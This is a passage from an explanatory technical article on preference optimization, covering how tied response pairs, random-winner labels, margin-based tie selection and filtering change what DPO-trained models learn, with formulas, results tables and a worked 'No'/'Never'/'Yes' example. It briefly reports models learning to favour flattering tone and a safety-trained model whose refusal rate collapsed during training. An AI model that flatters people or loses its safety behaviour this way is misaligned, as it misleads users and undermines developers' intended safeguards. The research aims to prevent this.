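The accuracy figures also come only from pairs with a recorded winner. The run is consistent with the claim that the Rao-Kupper loss can work in DPO, but it is weak evidence about ties.

### Random winners that helped

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) also reported, in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, that plain DPO improved when they added tied pairs and picked the winner of each at random. They wanted to stop models from relying on what they call spurious features, such as length or a flattering tone, which correlate with quality in the training data but do not contribute to it. Collecting more preferences of the same kind does not help, because the correlation remains however large the dataset becomes.

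The proposed remedy is to add pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features, with the winner of each pair chosen at random. On average, random labels have the same effect as labels of 0.5, so they reduce whatever weight the model has put on the spurious features. Because the responses in each pair are equally good, the added pairs don't affect the weight on quality.

For a simplified model with linear features and small margins, Moya and colleagues bound the size of the reduction. Let α be the share of clear preferences in the training data. Let λ be the variance of the spurious differences in ordinary pairs and σ² their variance in tied pairs. If the variances are the same for every spurious feature and the features are uncorrelated with one another, the weight on them shrinks to at most

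αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

of its former size. With 30% ties and equal variances, that is 70%. If the tied pairs differ more, with five times the variance, it is 32%.

They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with an invented task, recommending one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and other irrelevant details correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. The table gives the model's accuracy with this correlation intact, removed and reversed. The middle row comes from *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a 2026 post about the same work.

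| Training data | Correlation as in training | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preferences only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ strongly in them | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The models with ties trained on more pairs, because the ties were added to the full set of clear preferences. The post gives two reasons to doubt that the extra data explain the gain. First, in a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed near 25% as the number of clear preferences grew from 2,000 to 128,000, but rose to about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data. Second, the two kinds of tie in the hotel task gave different results even though there were equal numbers of each.

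A tie's usefulness depends on how wrong the model is about it. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to pick the most useful ties from a larger pool. Their formula for the gradient of a tie contains (β/2) · tanh(d/2), which is the half-label push multiplied by β. Here d is the tie's margin under a model already trained on the clear preferences. Assuming the spurious differences are normally distributed, they prove that the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to d · tanh(d/2). A tie with a margin of 2 therefore has about 12 times the expected benefit of a tie with a margin of 0.5, and a tie with a margin of zero has no expected benefit.

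Each tied pair consisted of the winner of an existing pair and a copy with only its irrelevant details changed. On hotels under reversed correlations, the 500 ties with the largest margins gave an accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. Even 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In another task, the safer of two responses was always better, but it usually contained more copies of an emoji in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

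Selecting the ties with the largest margins is safe in these experiments because the researchers constructed the pairs and know that the responses are equally good, but it would be riskier with ties that people report. A large margin on a reported tie could mean that the model relies on a spurious feature, or that the annotator missed a serious error in one response or could not judge either one. Selecting by margin would therefore also pick out the annotators' worst mistakes. Reported ties also include pairs with small differences in quality, and training on those would also reduce the weight the model gives to quality.

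The post also considers looking more closely at each near-tie and recording which response is slightly better, instead of using ties. The gain would be small because slight differences in quality teach the model little. The risk is larger, since a judge who is even slightly susceptible to irrelevant features will tend to pick the response that has more of them, and recording these choices could increase the model's reliance on those features. This is a reason not to force a choice on close pairs, even when annotators are conscientious.

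### Similar wording and lost probability

Close pairs also call for care because DPO can lower the probability of both responses while increasing the winner's relative to the loser's. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) found in *Smaug* that the winner's probability often falls during training, especially in datasets where the two responses differ by only a few words.

For example, suppose a model must answer with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and it represents the three words by the numbers 1, 1.5 and −1. A word's log-probability rises or falls with its number times h, an internal value that training can change. The reference model gives "No" 60%, "Never" 30% and "Yes" 10%. The dataset labels "No" as better than "Never". Because "No" has the smaller number, lowering h widens its lead over "Never", but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

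| Answer | Before | After lowering h by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (winner) | 60% | 39% |
| "Never" (loser) | 30% | 12% |
| "Yes" (not in the pair) | 10% | 49% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 2 to 3.3, so the DPO loss falls. But the model now answers "Yes" more often than either response in the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) report this effect with the same words in real language models in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and trace it to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs whose responses had the most similar representations largely prevented the drop.

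Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, note that the two responses in a pair often share identical or nearly identical passages, and they suspect that this content interferes with DPO. Their method reweights such passages instead of discarding the pair. An identical opening is harmless because its probability is the same in both responses and cancels. After the first difference, shared words follow different text, so their probabilities no longer cancel.

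Two responses can be worded almost identically and still differ in quality. For example, two proofs may differ in a single sign when only one of them is correct. Two translations can also be equally good with hardly a word in common. A filter that removes similar pairs would discard the proofs and keep the translations, while a filter that removes ties would do the opposite.

The harm in the example also depends on the pair having a winner. If the dataset had marked "No" and "Never" as a tie with a half label, the margin would have been zero and the pair would not have changed h. But if training on other pairs lowers the probability of both words equally, the margin stays at zero and training on the tie does not raise their probabilities again. Keeping the winner's probability from falling requires a separate term in the loss, such as the penalty that Pal and colleagues add.

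### Filtering and tie models have different baselines

Studies that favor filtering usually compare it with training on close or difficult pairs as ordinary wins. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that leaving out the pairs hardest for a model to learn improved its DPO win rates by 9–16% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of responses to instructions. This result does not isolate the effect of removing ties, because the hardest pairs would include mislabeled clear preferences and pairs too subtle for a small model, as well as near-ties with arbitrary winners, which no model can predict.

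This result agrees with one finding by Chen and colleagues, whose plain DPO models also did better without the tied pairs. It supports the decision by Llama 3's and Qwen2's developers to keep close pairs out of DPO. Chen and colleagues also compared dropping tied pairs with training on them without marking either response as the winner, a comparison that filtering studies do not make.

| Study | Source of the ties | Training on ties | Result compared with leaving ties out |
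|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, translation and summaries | Closest scores among samples | DPO with a winner | Worse task performance |
| Chen and colleagues, translation and summaries | Closest scores among samples | DPO-RK and DPO-D | Similar performance at lower KL divergence |
| Chen and colleagues, math | Two correct solutions | DPO-RK and DPO-D | More problems solved |
| Liu, Ge and Zhu | Marked by AI models | Rao-Kupper, θ = 5 | Higher accuracy, probably because of the threshold |
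| Moya, Semendinger and colleagues | Constructed | DPO with a random winner | Same accuracy on familiar data, much higher under reversed correlations |

Plain DPO with a winner for each tie made translations and summaries worse, but it did no harm on hotels and helped when correlations changed. Several differences between the tests could explain this conflict. The hotel model only had to name one of two options, so training on arbitrary winners could disturb little text, whereas a translation model has to write whole sentences. If each prompt in Chen and colleagues' data supplied one clear and one tied pair, half of their training pairs were ties, compared with 30% for the hotels. The translation and summary tests also did not reverse any correlation, so a model that had stopped relying on spurious features would have gained nothing there.

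The choice of winner could matter too. Moya and colleagues warn that the random labels must favor each side equally often to avoid introducing a bias. If a score determines the winner of a near-tie, the labels can favor whatever that score slightly overvalues, such as a certain length.

The hotel experiments used random winners and did not test half labels, which give the same average gradient without the noise. Half labels are easier to try for a developer who already has tied pairs, because they need no threshold or new likelihood.
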